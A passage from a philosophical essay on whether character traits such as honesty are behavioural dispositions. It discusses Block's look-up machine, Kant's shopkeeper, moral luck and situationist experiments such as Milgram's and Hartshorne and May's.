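They illustrate it with a pocket calculator. Its display holds only ten digits, but we tend to think the processor does the adding and the small display merely gets in the way. Perhaps some part of the brain adds in the same sense. Handfield and Bird reply that we would still need a reason to choose the processor rather than, say, the processor together with the memory, because without the memory the processor may do little more than add one pair of digits at a time. They don't claim the problem is insoluble, and suggest that the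 reason might be what a part of the brain evolved to do.

Kripke finds in Wittgenstein a solution that still lets us say people mean something by "plus". As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* describes it, we may say that a woman means plus if we see that her answers agree with ours in enough cases, and no further fact about her has to make this true. Her observed conduct would then entitle us to make a claim about her that nothing in her grounds. But many philosophers would accept this solution only as a last resort, because it gives up the natural thought that she meant plus before anybody checked her answers.

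The dispositional answer has fewer problems with honesty than with "plus". Honesty does not extend to situations that would take two hundred years to deal with. An honest person can also lapse without our having to say she was following some strange rule, because honesty is a tendency and we judge lapses by moral standards, which do not depend on what she meant by anything. A cashier who would steal in some situation that has not yet arisen differs from an honest cashier in the same way that Van differs from Don, and that difference is real even if the manager never discovers it.

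### Block's look-up machine

The two cashiers would behave differently in some situation, but Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, describes a machine that would reply as sensibly as a person in every conversation, and argues that it still lacks something the person has. He is arguing against a view close to Ryle's, that being intelligent, meaning able to think at all, is the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone might say. Block speaks of a capacity because someone who is paralysed or pretending to be stupid can still think. The view developed from the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

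The machine works as follows:

1. Programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour. The list is finite, because people can type only so many words in that time.
2. They keep only the conversations in which the second speaker always makes sense. To make the replies convincing, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
3. A judge types a sentence. The machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types the second sentence.
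4. The judge types a reply. The machine finds the conversations that begin with these three sentences, picks one, and types the fourth. It continues in this way until the hour is over.

This machine can respond sensibly to whatever the judge types, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it produces a good pun, that is because one of the programmers thought of it. Block compares the machine with a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's moves are brilliant, but they are no evidence that he is good at chess.

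Block concludes that the capacity to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence, and that it also matters how the replies are produced. He calls this view *psychologism*. His argument rules out only one kind of process as too simple, so intelligent beings need not work as people do. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to deny that Martians were intelligent if they wrote for our journals and made films we enjoyed, even if their minds worked on quite different principles. So Block can also agree that the colleague with the unusual brain scan was honest all along.

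Block argues that a machine with the same tapes, assembled by a cosmic accident, would be no cleverer, because it would still find its replies by searching a list. This answers the objection that the machine seems stupid only because it repeats its programmers' thoughts. Block's answer seems right, and we can trust the intuition that the machine is stupid more than most intuitions about strange machines, because we know how it arrives at every reply and that it never works anything out.

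### Whether the machine could exist

The list would be enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the number of different outputs 1,000 words long is

> 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁶⁹⁹

Most of these are gibberish, so Block also considers a smaller figure that counts only conversations made of meaningful sentences. He assumes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences, a number he admits is arbitrary, and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them, which still gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, cites an upper limit of roughly 10¹²² bits for any process we could observe, so neither list could exist in our universe. A rough estimate in *Only T3-AI can reach human-level intelligence* (2015) suggests that a network the size of a human brain could store a separate response to every three-word sentence but not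 to every five-word one.

Many people think that this defeats Block's example. Block replies that the machine only needs to be possible in the sense that its description contains no contradiction, because his opponents are making a claim about what "intelligent" *means*. That is a good answer to a follower of Ryle. If someone defined a square as a shape with four equal sides, we could refute the definition by describing a diamond, even if nobody had the materials to make one.

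Daniel Dennett suggested to Block that the definition should exclude such machines by requiring something to reply sensibly without a search that grows exponentially, as theirs does with every extra sentence. But this condition concerns what goes on inside the machine, so anyone who adopts it has accepted psychologism. Block also doubts that it excludes enough. He imagines a computer that predicts what you will type by calculating the path of every particle in your body. It needs no enormous list, and he thinks it isn't intelligent either. He admits that he has not fully argued for this, and the case is much less convincing than the first, because the calculation would have to follow everything that happens in your brain.

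The size of the list matters much more when we ask what conduct is *evidence* of. The list would be too large to exist, so anything that talks sensibly for an hour must do it in some other way. *The Information-theoretic and Algorithmic Approach to Human, Animal and Artificial Cognition* (2015) draws this conclusion about the human mind. Aaronson describes a similar argument about computers, that to explain how a compact program could pass Turing's test, we would have to suppose that it represented abstract concepts and could learn and reason. He is rightly reluctant to infer that such a program would be conscious, but the argument shows how conduct alone can support a conclusion about what is inside.

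The conclusion is fairly weak, though, because it excludes a complete list but not a shorter list combined with some tricks. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program that imitated a psychiatrist, largely by picking out words such as "father" and turning the user's statements into questions. His secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block suggests that, because most people get bored and stop listening, a program with a moderate number of stored conversations and some tricks of this kind might converse as well as they do.

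*Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses the idea that language models draw their outputs from a kind of look-up table learned in training. A model that worked only in this way could not cope with inputs unlike those in its training data, so a tester could detect it by asking unfamiliar questions. This test would not detect Block's machine, because its list already contains every question.

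### A missing disposition or the wrong kind of cause

Block's machine is disposed to reply sensibly when someone types to it. The simple conditional analysis implies this, because the machine would do so. Lewis's analysis implies it too, because having the recorded tapes is an intrinsic property of the machine that, together with the judge's question, causes the reply. The arrangement of marks on the tapes may even be categorical, as shape is.

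Block's machine does not show that a disposition needs an intrinsic ground, since the machine has one. If Block is right, it lacks the right *kind* of ground. Anyone who argues that intelligence takes more than conduct therefore needs to require more than an internal cause of that conduct, since the machine's tapes are such a cause.

Lewis could explain the case by appealing to what "intelligent" means. He thought that fragile things are disposed to break by a certain direct and standard process, so the styrofoam dish isn't fragile. We might say that intelligent replies likewise have to come from thinking, so Block's machine only mimics intelligence. But the Hater of Styrofoam was outside the dish, and a tester could remove his influence by striking the dish where he couldn't hear it. The look-up mechanism is inside the machine, so no change of surroundings will reveal it.

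Schwitzgebel can give a different answer, because his profile for belief includes dispositions to enter other mental states as well as to act. The machine does not become more confident when it is given a good argument, or start to wonder about something it said earlier, although it may type that it has. So on his account it does lack dispositions, but they are inner ones that its conduct does not reveal. Only someone who counts outward conduct alone has to call the machine intelligent.

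### When tests of conduct are enough

Varied tests are enough when the hypotheses worth taking seriously predict different behaviour in some situation that the tester can arrange and that the person or thing would not treat as a test. The manager can tell an honest cashier from one who only wants to look honest by switching off the camera, without a theory of what goes on in his head. She also doesn't have to rule out every hypothesis she can think of. If the till never holds more than £500, it doesn't matter to her whether he would steal £1 million.

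Other situations are impossible or wrong to arrange. A government cannot give an officer a real order to launch nuclear missiles just to find out how he would respond, and a drill may not be convincing enough. In such cases, evidence about what is inside may be the only way to distinguish the remaining hypotheses. It certainly is for Block's machine, because the machine and the person it imitates would say the same things in any conversation. Someone who opened the machine would find the tapes. Cutting out a short piece of tape would remove only the conversations recorded there, whereas a small brain injury would be very unlikely to leave a person unable to discuss the weather on one particular afternoon but otherwise unharmed.

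Internal evidence can also help with sums that nobody has tried yet. However many sums a tester gives a calculator, some quus-like functions will fit every answer so far. An engineer who opens it may find a single circuit that adds each pair of digits and carries a 1 to the next pair whenever the total is ten or more. She then has good reason to expect 125 for 68 + 57, since a quus calculator would need an extra part to check whether a number had reached 57. Lewis gave Kripke a similar answer, arguing that a person who means plus goes on in the same way when the numbers get bigger, and that nothing in her amounts to an intention to do something else. Kripke's sceptic would ask what makes this an adding circuit and not a faulty quadding circuit, but the engineer can predict its answers without settling that question.

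She can do this because she understands how the circuit works. Nobody understands in that much detail how a brain produces an honest answer, so a brain scan for honesty would have to rely on a correlation, as engineers do when they use a polariscope reading to predict how a pane will break. Researchers would first have to scan people they already knew to be honest and people they already knew to be image-managers. If they chose the honest group by watching how people behaved in front of a camera, that group would include image-managers too, and the scan would do little to help the manager tell which kind of cashier she had hired.

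## Whether a character trait requires the right motives

The manager assumed that an image-manager is not honest, however often he tells the truth. Most philosophers who write about character would agree with her. They think an honest person tells the truth for the right reasons, and a person's reasons seem to be part of what goes on inside him. This challenges the view that the pattern of conduct is enough, even if that view is right about glass.

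### Aristotle's three conditions

Aristotle, in *Nicomachean Ethics*, holds that people become just by doing just acts, as they become builders by building. But anybody who does just acts would seem to be just already. He replies that a man can write a grammatical sentence by luck, or because somebody told him what to write, without being a grammarian. Similarly, a boy who returns a borrowed knife because his father is watching does what a just person would do, but he doesn't do it as a just person would. For that, he has to meet three conditions:

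1. He knows what he is doing.
2. He chooses the act, and chooses it for its own sake.
3. He acts from a firm and unchanging character.

A potter needs only knowledge, because a well-made pot is good whatever his motives were. Aristotle thinks virtue also requires choosing virtuous acts for their own sake and acting from a stable character, and that these two conditions count for everything while knowledge counts for little.

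The condition about firm character is too strict for single acts. Hurka (2006) points out in *Virtuous act, virtuous dispositions* that people use words like "brave" for particular acts and feelings as well as for lasting traits. A timid man who once runs into a burning house to save a neighbour has done something brave, even if he would never do it again and we wouldn't call him a brave man.

Aristotle also thinks that feelings are a sign of character. Someone who gladly abstains from a pleasure is temperate, while someone who abstains but resents it is self-indulgent. Later writers usually classify the resentful abstainer separately as *continent*, meaning that he does the right thing despite wanting to do something else. Miller (2023) describes a virtuous person as having no inappropriate desires to overcome. Rachana Kamtekar accordingly defines virtues as dispositions to respond appropriately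 "in judgment, feeling, and action" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character*, 2016).

### Kant's shopkeeper

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same fair price, so that even a child can safely buy from him. The shopkeeper does this because a reputation for cheating would be bad for business. Velleman compares him with another shopkeeper, who would prefer to short-change his customers but doesn't, solely because it is forbidden. Kant thinks only the reluctant shopkeeper's act has "moral worth".

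Aristotle would agree about the profit-minded shopkeeper but would think less of the reluctant one, who wants to cheat. So philosophers who agree that honesty requires the right motive may disagree about what that motive is. Most of us are less strict than either of them. We would call a shopkeeper honest if he dealt fairly because he respected his customers, hated lying, or thought it was his duty, but not if he cared about fair dealing only for what he could get out of it.

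Fair prices are poor *evidence* of honesty in a town where they are profitable, just as truthful acts are when performed on camera. Kant also held that no number of fair prices *makes* a shopkeeper honest. He thought it always doubtful whether anyone had acted strictly from duty, but he still considered the motive important. If honesty requires a motive that nobody can ever be sure of, anyone who calls a shopkeeper honest must do so without certainty.

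### Traits as wants and aversions

In "Traits of Character" (1970), the American philosopher Richard Brandt argued that most character traits are fairly lasting wants and aversions, which makes the motive part of the trait itself. A sympathetic person, for instance, wants other people not to suffer, and wants it at least as much as we expect of people generally. On this account, an honest person has a standing aversion to deceiving others. She may still deceive someone if she wants something else more, or if she doesn't realise that what she is saying is misleading.

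Brandt was partly replying to Alston, who in another 1970 paper had distinguished traits from "deeper lying" characteristics such as wants. Alston gives a test for telling them apart in *Traits, Consistency and Conceptual Alternatives for Personality Theory*. It is contradictory to say that a man is very cooperative but rarely complies with reasonable requests, because being cooperative consists in complying with a lot of them. But he could, without contradiction, have a strong need for close relationships and rarely do anything about it, perhaps because he is afraid of rejection.

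According to Alston, a desire, together with a belief about how to satisfy it, produces only a tendency to act. A student who wants to go to a party has a tendency to walk to the garage, but because she also wants to finish a paper, she has a tendency to walk to her study. She acts on whichever tendency is stronger. A person may therefore never act on a strong desire if a stronger one always opposes it.

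Honesty passes Alston's test for a trait, because it is contradictory to say that a woman is very honest but usually lies when it suits her. But a man could go his whole life without lying and still not be honest, if his only reason was fear of getting caught. So honesty seems to require both a pattern of conduct and a motive behind it, which neither Brandt's account nor Alston's test fully captures.

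On Alston's account, even calling the man "cooperative" implies that something fairly stable in his constitution is responsible for his complying, without specifying what. This is close to Lewis's requirement of an intrinsic basis. Calling him "honest" also restricts what kind of thing may be responsible. A fear of getting caught would not qualify, even though it is as internal to him as a dislike of lying.

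A further question is whether an honest person's honesty is anything more than her wants and beliefs. Miller thinks traits reduce to such mental states, but *Against Reductivist Character Realism* argues that people who believe in traits should resist the reduction. If respect for customers and hatred of lying can each make a shopkeeper honest, then honesty can't be identical with either, just as elasticity can't be identical with both the structure of rubber and that of steel. Even if honesty isn't identical with any one of these motives, an honest person might still need to have at least one of them or another like them.

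### What he would do if honesty stopped paying

A follower of Ryle can accept nearly all of this and give the same reply as in the case of the cashier and the camera. The test is what each shopkeeper would do if honesty stopped paying. The profit-minded one would overcharge a tourist about to leave the country, and the reluctant one would not.

Plato describes the ideal version of this test in the *Republic*, where a ring makes its wearer invisible and lets him steal without risk. Glaucon, one of the speakers, suggests that nobody who had the ring would stay just. Kupperman (2001), in *The Indispensability of Character*, thinks Plato expects his readers to make an exception of Socrates. At the end of the *Republic*, the souls of the dead choose their next lives, and a man who had lived virtuously in a well-ordered city chooses to be a tyrant. He had been good out of habit, in a place with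 few temptations. Kupperman says the obvious comment is that he was never truly virtuous. A follower of Ryle can explain this by saying that the man would have behaved badly at any time if somebody had offered him enough power.

This answer works for Kant's shopkeeper, but other cases are harder. Suppose a shopkeeper believes that God sees every sale and sends cheats to hell. He thinks cheating could never benefit him, even if he had a ring of invisibility. We could ask what he would do if he lost his faith, but losing it might also change his motives. He might start to care about his customers, much as Martin's machine makes a dead wire live when somebody touches it. He would then deal fairly without his faith, even though he was not an honest person while he believed.

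We could still look at more of his conduct. Suppose he discovers that his scales were faulty and he has been overcharging people for months through no fault of his own. He is sure that God will neither blame him nor require him to repay them. Whether he tries to find them anyway would be evidence about his motives.

Another shopkeeper gives the right change today because he wants the customer to come back. He has never needed his conscience to keep him honest, because honesty has always been profitable, but it would stop him if he were ever about to cheat. The test counts him as honest because he would stay honest even if it became unprofitable. That seems right about his character, but his conscience played no part in what he did today, so by Kant's standard the act has no moral worth. What a person would do in other situations is a better guide to his character than to his reason for a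 particular act. To find out why he gave the right change this time, we need evidence of what caused him to do it.

### Motives as causal roles

*Functionalists* hold that a mental state is the kind of state it is because of its causal role, meaning its causes and effects. Alston defines desire this way. To desire a goal is to be in a state that, combined with the belief that an action would help to reach the goal, produces a tendency to take that action. Combined with the belief that one has reached the goal, the same state produces a tendency to feel elated. The definition doesn't include what the state is made of or what it is like in itself.

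If this is right, anyone who says honesty requires the right motive is asking for a certain kind of internal organisation. The demand rules out Block's machine, which has nothing inside it that works like a desire to tell the truth. It also explains what the idle conscience lacks, since that conscience did not produce the act. And it distinguishes the continent person from the virtuous one even if they always behave alike, because only the continent person has a tendency to do wrong that a stronger tendency defeats. But the demand doesn't require the motive to have a categorical nature, so Kant's shopkeeper supports only the weaker reading of "intrinsic ground".

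As with belief, conduct is evidence of a motive only if we make assumptions about the person's other states of mind. Alston compares statements about desires with the statement that an atom has a free electron in its outer shell, which implies nothing observable until we add a good deal of theory.

Both replies have the most trouble explaining feeling. Suppose a being has some state that plays every causal role compassion plays in us. The being notices when people suffer, goes out of its way to help, and keeps thinking about their troubles afterwards, but it feels nothing. A follower of Ryle would call it compassionate because of what it does, and a functionalist would because of how its states work together. Many people would disagree with both, because they think compassion includes feeling sorry for others.

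Their objection is much stronger for some traits than for others. Compassion and cruelty seem to involve feeling by definition, since a cruel person enjoys other people's pain or is at least unmoved by it. Honesty seems to depend less on feeling. An unfeeling being that reliably chose to tell the truth for its own sake would meet Aristotle's three conditions, though it would not fit his further remark that a good person takes pleasure in acting well.

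Philosophers who define pain by how it feels believe that feelings are categorical. If they are right, a compassionate person needs something categorical. This is the only point about motives that might support the stronger reading, but it relies on a disputed theory of consciousness and applies only to traits that involve feeling.

### Cruelty and cowardice that nothing puts to the test

In "Moral Luck" (1979), the American philosopher Thomas Nagel described a man who left Germany for Argentina on business in 1930 and led a quiet, harmless life there. If he had stayed, he might have become an officer in a concentration camp. Philosophers call this *circumstantial* moral luck, because the difference between the emigrant and an actual officer depends on the situations they happened to face. It isn't obvious whether the emigrant is cruel.

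The fact that he would have become an officer does not show that he is cruel now. Ten years of propaganda, fear and promotion might have *made* him cruel, in which case he is like a dead wire that a machine would have switched on. It is better to ask what he would do tomorrow, as he now is, if somebody put a helpless prisoner in his power. If he would enjoy tormenting the prisoner because of a contempt for weak people that he already has, it seems right to call him cruel.

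Alvarez (2017), in *Are Character Traits Dispositions?*, denies that anyone has a character trait they have never manifested in any way. Mumford had asked whether there is any fact of the matter about the bravery of a woman who has never been in a position to act bravely, or who was drunk when the occasion came. Alvarez answers that the woman isn't brave, although it may be true that she would have been brave in the right circumstances. This is similar to Hampshire's view that a generous man must have done something generous, except that Alvarez does not reduce the trait to a record of acts.

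Aristotle remarks that someone could apparently have virtue while asleep, or even through a lifetime of inactivity. But he also thinks that people acquire virtues only by practice, so it is hard to see how someone who never did anything could have become brave.

Alvarez's answer is plausible if the woman's courage would develop only when she needed it. It is less plausible if she already has everything a brave person has, including settled priorities and a steady response to fear, and lacks only an occasion to show it, such as a fire or a war. Calling her "not brave" groups her with people who would run away, yet anyone choosing a companion for a dangerous journey would have good reason to treat her differently from them.

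There may still be no definite answer for many people. A man might stand his ground against a dog but not a gun, or on Monday but not after a sleepless night. Kupperman points out that some trait words allow for this. Calling someone "capable of great cruelty" implies that he would probably be cruel on some occasions and that nobody should be surprised, but not that there is any particular occasion on which he would more likely than not be cruel.

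We can sometimes be justified in calling an untested person cruel or cowardly, but only on indirect evidence. For example, the emigrant may laugh when a waiter drops a tray, or tease his children until they cry. Brandt thought there could be evidence of courage in people who had never faced danger. Alvarez replies that the evidence would have to be related qualities they had already shown, such as independence or integrity. She takes this to support her view that traits must show themselves, but it supports only the weaker claim that we need some manifestation to *know* about a trait. If the emigrant is also careful never to let his contempt show, he may be cruel even though no one would be justified in saying so.

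### Predicting people and blaming them

A supplier doesn't need to know the motives of Kant's shopkeeper to predict whether he will pay his bills, as long as his reputation will continue to matter to him. She needs to know them only if that is about to change, for instance because he plans to sell the shop and move abroad. Even then, she could make a prediction without knowing much about him if she had figures on how often departing shopkeepers leave their bills unpaid.

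Such figures are no basis for praise or blame. Alvarez observes that even an accurate statistic about a group does not justify attributing a trait to a member who has not shown it. If most departing shopkeepers cheat, the supplier may reasonably ask this one to pay in advance, but she has no right to call him a cheat. *Character, global and local* similarly argues that treating traits purely as responses to stimuli would hinder the ethical purposes for which we need a theory of character, and that we should keep the older idea of traits as inner inclinations.

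Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, makes praise and blame depend on whether an agent is *committed* to a norm. A committed agent is prepared to criticise itself, or accept criticism, when it fails to live up to the norm. An agent that follows a norm without being committed to it merely conforms and deserves no praise. A committed agent that breaks the norm is accountable and, at first sight, blameworthy.

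Fleig-Goldstein proposes a test of commitment that does not require looking inside the agent, which he thinks will remain too hard with AI systems for the foreseeable future. An agent is committed to an aim if, when its limitations change, it switches strategies to keep pursuing the aim as well as it can. For example, a bookkeeper who cares about accuracy will start writing out her working when she is tired. He compares this to a memory test, which can show that someone remembers a certain amount without showing where the brain stores it.

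The test shows that an agent is committed to something, but someone who is managing his image will also take extra care to look honest when he is tired. To find out whether he is committed to honesty or to his reputation, we would still have to see what he does when being honest would not help his reputation.

Blaming the emigrant is harder to justify than calling him cruel. Nagel observed that we judge people for what they actually do and not just for what they would have done. Michael Zimmerman argued in 2002 that this is a mistake, because if the emigrant would freely have done what the officer did, he is just as blameworthy, even though there is nothing he is to blame *for*. Norvin Richards had suggested in 1986 that the two may deserve the same treatment, but that we are entitled to treat the officer more harshly because his acts have shown us what he is like.

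Zimmerman's conclusion requires a fact about what the emigrant would freely have done over ten years in another country, which is much more doubtful than a fact about his present contempt for weak people. Richards's suggestion is easier to accept, at least if we compare the officer with an emigrant who is already cruel. It also explains why a prison governor who had heard how the emigrant treats waiters could reasonably refuse to hire him as a guard, even though no court could punish him for what he might have done in Germany.

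## What experiments on people show about stable character

A prison governor who refuses to hire the emigrant assumes that a man who enjoys humiliating waiters would also enjoy humiliating prisoners. Most judgements of character involve a similar inference from conduct in one kind of situation to conduct in another. Psychologists have tested how reliable this inference is since the 1920s. If it is never reliable, nobody has a trait as broad as honesty or cruelty, and there is little point in asking what such a trait rests on inside a person.

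### Stability and consistency

The philosopher John Doris distinguishes between stability and consistency in how people show a trait such as honesty. A person's honesty is *stable* if she acts honestly whenever a similar situation recurs. It is *consistent* if she acts honestly across many different kinds of situation, including those that make honesty hard. A cashier who hands back every surplus banknote shows stable honesty. If he also fills in his tax return truthfully and tells his wife about his debts, his honesty is consistent too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a global trait in Doris's sense requires both stability and consistency, whereas a local trait requires only stability.

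Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May's *Studies in Deceit* (1928) is the classic study of whether honesty carries over from one situation to another. They gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal with no apparent risk of getting caught. In some tests, children marked their own answers after the researchers had secretly recorded the originals. In others, they reported their own athletics scores or handled coins they could have kept. Children who cheated in one test tended to cheat again in a similar one, but the correlation between different kinds of test averaged only a little over 0.2, where 1 means that one score predicts the other perfectly and 0 means that it doesn't help at all. So a teacher who knew that a girl had changed her spelling answers knew little about whether she would pocket a coin. Hartshorne and May concluded that children have a collection of specific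 habits rather than a single trait of honesty.

### The situationist argument

In the late 1990s Doris and another American philosopher, Gilbert Harman, used findings like these to make an argument known as *situationism*. They reasoned that if most people had virtues and vices as global traits, well-designed experiments would show most people acting accordingly. Because the experiments do not show this, they concluded that most people lack such traits. Doris and Harman concentrated on compassion because psychologists have studied helping far more than any other moral conduct.

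In 1972 Alice Isen and Paula Levin left a dime in the coin slot of a public telephone for some users to find. A woman then dropped some papers nearby. Of those who had found a dime, 88 per cent helped her pick them up, compared with 4 per cent of the others. Only 41 people took part, and later researchers had trouble replicating the result. Other studies, however, have also found that people in a good mood help more.

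In a 1969 experiment by Bibb Latané and Judith Rodin, participants heard a crash and a woman's scream from the next room, as if a bookcase had fallen on her. Of the participants who were alone, 70 per cent tried to help, compared with 7 per cent of those sitting with a stranger who did nothing.

Stanley Milgram told participants to give a man in another room a stronger electric shock each time he got an answer wrong. The participants did not know that the man was an actor and the shocks were fake. In the fifth version of the experiment, 80 per cent continued to at least 270 volts, by which point the man was screaming and demanding his release, and 65 per cent went all the way to 450 volts.

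Harman and Doris's argument concerns what people's good conduct depended on, not just the fact that some behaved badly. Many people behaved well. In a version of Milgram's experiment where two authorities gave conflicting orders at 150 volts, participants stopped there or one step later. But a compassionate person would not need to find ten cents before helping somebody, and would not ignore a scream because a stranger had ignored it. Doris allows that a few people may be compassionate, so his conclusion is about most people.

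### What the experiments leave open

These three experiments compared groups and put each participant in one situation once, so none of them measured consistency directly. Suppose we could rank a hundred people by how readily they help, and that the first seventy would help when alone but only the first seven would help beside a passive stranger. The rates would be 70 and 7 per cent, as Latané and Rodin found, yet the ranking would be the same in both situations. Similarly, the toughened pane is harder to break than the annealed one, even though a sledgehammer breaks both.

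Montmarquet (2003), in *Moral Character and Social Science Research*, argues that even if the saying that every man has his price is true, people may have very different prices. Milgram's participants did differ in how much pressure they withstood, so his results are compatible with lasting differences in compassion. They are much harder to reconcile with the idea that most people are compassionate by the standard we would like to apply.

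Some critics reply that the participants were compassionate but had competing motives. The psychologists John Sabini and Maury Silver argued in 2005 that people in a confusing emergency are afraid of looking foolish and do not realise how strongly this affects them. Others suggest that Milgram's participants had a second virtue, obedience, which outweighed their compassion. The competing motive would then mask the disposition to act compassionately, as packing masks a glass's fragility by keeping it from breaking.

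But the packing is outside the glass, whereas a fear of embarrassment is inside the person and stays with them across situations. Handfield and Bird's objection to permanent masks inside a person therefore applies here too. If a man's fear of looking silly nearly always outweighs his concern for others, it seems wrong to say that he is compassionate and that the fear masks his compassion. He cares somewhat about other people, but more about not looking silly. The reply does succeed against the view that the situation explains the conduct and the person's own states do not, since the stranger's silence has its effect through what the participant fears and believes.

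Montmarquet reports that Gopal Sreenivasan sets three conditions for a fair test of a trait. The participant must see the situation as calling for the trait, the act must be central to the trait, and there must be no overriding moral reason to act otherwise. Pocketing stray change, which some researchers counted as dishonest, may fail the second condition, because a child who keeps a coin she finds may never lie to anyone.

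Montmarquet accepts the condition about overriding reasons but not the one about how the participant sees the situation. In a 1973 experiment, John Darley and Daniel Batson sent theology students past a man slumped in a doorway. About six in ten of the students with time to spare offered help, but only one in ten of those who were late did. For Montmarquet, failing to see that the man needed help does not excuse a student, because noticing such things is part of being compassionate. This seems right about compassion but less convincing about honesty, since a child who sincerely thinks that found coins belong to the finder is not deceiving anybody.

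Experimenters also choose the situation, whereas in ordinary life people often choose their own. Montmarquet says he pays his bills promptly, while a neighbour runs up debts by spending on his mistresses. Montmarquet might behave no better in the neighbour's position, but his character helps explain why he isn't in it. Experiments that assign people to situations at random deliberately remove this effect of character.

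Finally, laboratory emergencies may not represent real ones well. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2019) examined 219 street-camera recordings of public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. The conflicts ranged from heated arguments to serious violence. In 90.9 per cent of the recordings, at least one bystander tried to calm the conflict or help the victim, for example by pulling an aggressor away. On average, about sixteen bystanders were present and nearly four of them intervened.

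This is good news for victims, but it is a weak reply to Doris. If each of sixteen people had only a 7 per cent chance of helping, and they acted independently, the chance that at least one would help is

> 1 − 0.93¹⁶ ≈ 0.69

So somebody would help in more than two thirds of cases even if individuals were as passive as Latané and Rodin's participants. Philpot and colleagues say that they did not test whether a person is less likely to help in company than alone. They also counted everyone except the two original opponents as a bystander, including any friends of the opponents, and counted a calming gesture as intervening. But the recordings show that the 7 per cent figure is a poor guide to how bystanders behave on streets at night, since roughly a quarter of them intervened, some at risk to themselves.

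### Narrow traits and mixed traits

Many defenders of Aristotle accept that most people lack the virtues, as Aristotle himself did. He wrote that most people avoid wrongdoing out of fear of punishment rather than shame. On this view, the experiments confirm what he expected, but the question of what most people have in place of the virtues remains open.

Doris proposes that people have local traits, which are tied to particular kinds of situation. A woman may be honest in court and dishonest in love, with no broader trait of honesty or dishonesty. Christian Miller, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's article on the subject, prefers *mixed* traits. These are global, but they combine good dispositions with bad ones, so they are neither virtues nor vices. For example, a man may be disposed, at work, at home and in the street, to help when he feels cheerful or guilty and to hold back when he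 might embarrass himself.

The two proposals can fit the same failures. A man who helped with the papers and ignored the scream may have two narrow traits, or one broad trait that includes a fear of embarrassment. If Miller is right, an observer who knows that embarrassment matters to this man can predict how he will act in a new kind of situation, whereas if people have only narrow traits, she has to observe him there first. Testing this requires observing the same people many times in different situations, which the famous experiments did not do.

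### Why averages are steadier than acts

Psychologists who did observe people repeatedly found that their conduct is hard to predict act by act and quite easy to predict on average. A formula that Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910 explains why. Let *r* be the correlation between two single acts and *k* the number of acts in an average. The correlation between that average and the average of *k* further acts of the same sort is

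> *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If any two honest or dishonest acts correlate at 0.2, roughly as in Hartshorne and May's tests, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a correlation of 0.56 between two averages of five acts each (1 ÷ 1.8) and 0.83 between two averages of twenty (4 ÷ 4.8). Each act depends on many things besides honesty, such as how well the child slept or how much the child wanted the coin. Over many acts these influences tend to cancel out, while whatever the acts have in common accumulates.

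The same assumptions imply that no record, however long, makes a person's next act easy to predict. The average of twenty acts correlates with one further act at about 0.41, and adding more acts can never raise the correlation above the square root of 0.2, about 0.45. A manager with years of records can estimate fairly well which cashiers will lose her the most money next year, but she will often be wrong about whether a particular cashier will keep the banknote in front of him.

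In 1979 the American psychologist Seymour Epstein had students record their feelings and behaviour every day for several weeks. Records from one day usually predicted those from another poorly, with correlations typically below 0.3. When he compared averages over about two weeks, many correlations rose above 0.8. William Fleeson (2001) had students report several times a day how talkative, hard-working or anxious they had just been. The typical student went through almost the whole range, so introverts were sometimes as talkative as extraverts. But a student's average in one half of the reports was very close to their average in the other half.

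These studies refute the claim that people have no lasting characteristics of their own, but they are mainly evidence of stability. A student behaves similarly from one fortnight to the next partly because she has the same lectures and friends. Walter Mischel and Philip Peake (1982) looked for consistency across different kinds of conscientiousness, including punctuality and the neatness of notes, in students at one American college. Even after they averaged over repeated occasions, the correlation between one kind and another was only around 0.1.

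Defenders of broad traits can also apply the formula here. Averages over twenty *kinds* of conduct would correlate at 0.69 even if single kinds correlated at 0.1. So being punctual and taking neat notes probably do have something in common, but it contributes little to either. Doris, however, requires a global trait to show itself reliably in each kind of situation, and a person can have a high average despite failing in one kind every time.

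### If-then profiles

An average can also hide a pattern. Suppose one boy is very aggressive when other children tease him but calm when an adult tells him off, and another boy is the opposite. Their average levels of aggression may be identical, but anyone who looked after them would think they had different characters.

Mischel and Yuichi Shoda, with colleagues, recorded how aggressively individual children at a summer camp behaved in several situations, such as when another child teased or approached them and when an adult warned them. Each child's behaviour changed with the situation, but tended to do so in a pattern of its own. Mischel and Shoda describe each pattern with a set of "if … then" statements, which is very close to what Ryle meant by a multi-track disposition.

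They also explain what produces the pattern. A person has relatively lasting beliefs, desires, goals and ways of interpreting events, and which of these a situation activates depends on how the person interprets it. A man may become defensive both at the bowling alley and in the office because he thinks people in both places are criticising him, although an observer would see little similarity. This is one reason conduct may look inconsistent when researchers classify situations themselves rather than by how the person sees them.

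The psychologist John Johnson complained in 1999 that the model only relabels desires, beliefs and abilities with fashionable jargon. That is partly true, but the stability of the profiles is a finding, since they could have turned out to be noise. The model does not support Miller's view over Doris's, because a child's profile might consist of one broad pattern or several narrow ones. We also cannot identify, from the profiles alone, the beliefs and desires that are supposed to produce them.

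### A common cause or a network of habits

The American psychologist Gordon Allport thought that traits must exist inside people. In *Personality* (1937) he described a trait as a system in the mind and nervous system that leads a person to treat many stimuli as equivalent and respond to them in equivalent ways. He therefore did not accept Hartshorne and May's conclusion. They had grouped acts by their own idea of honesty, and a child who seems inconsistent by that standard may be consistent in another way. For instance, a boy may cheat at games and tell the truth to his teacher because in both cases he wants people to admire him.

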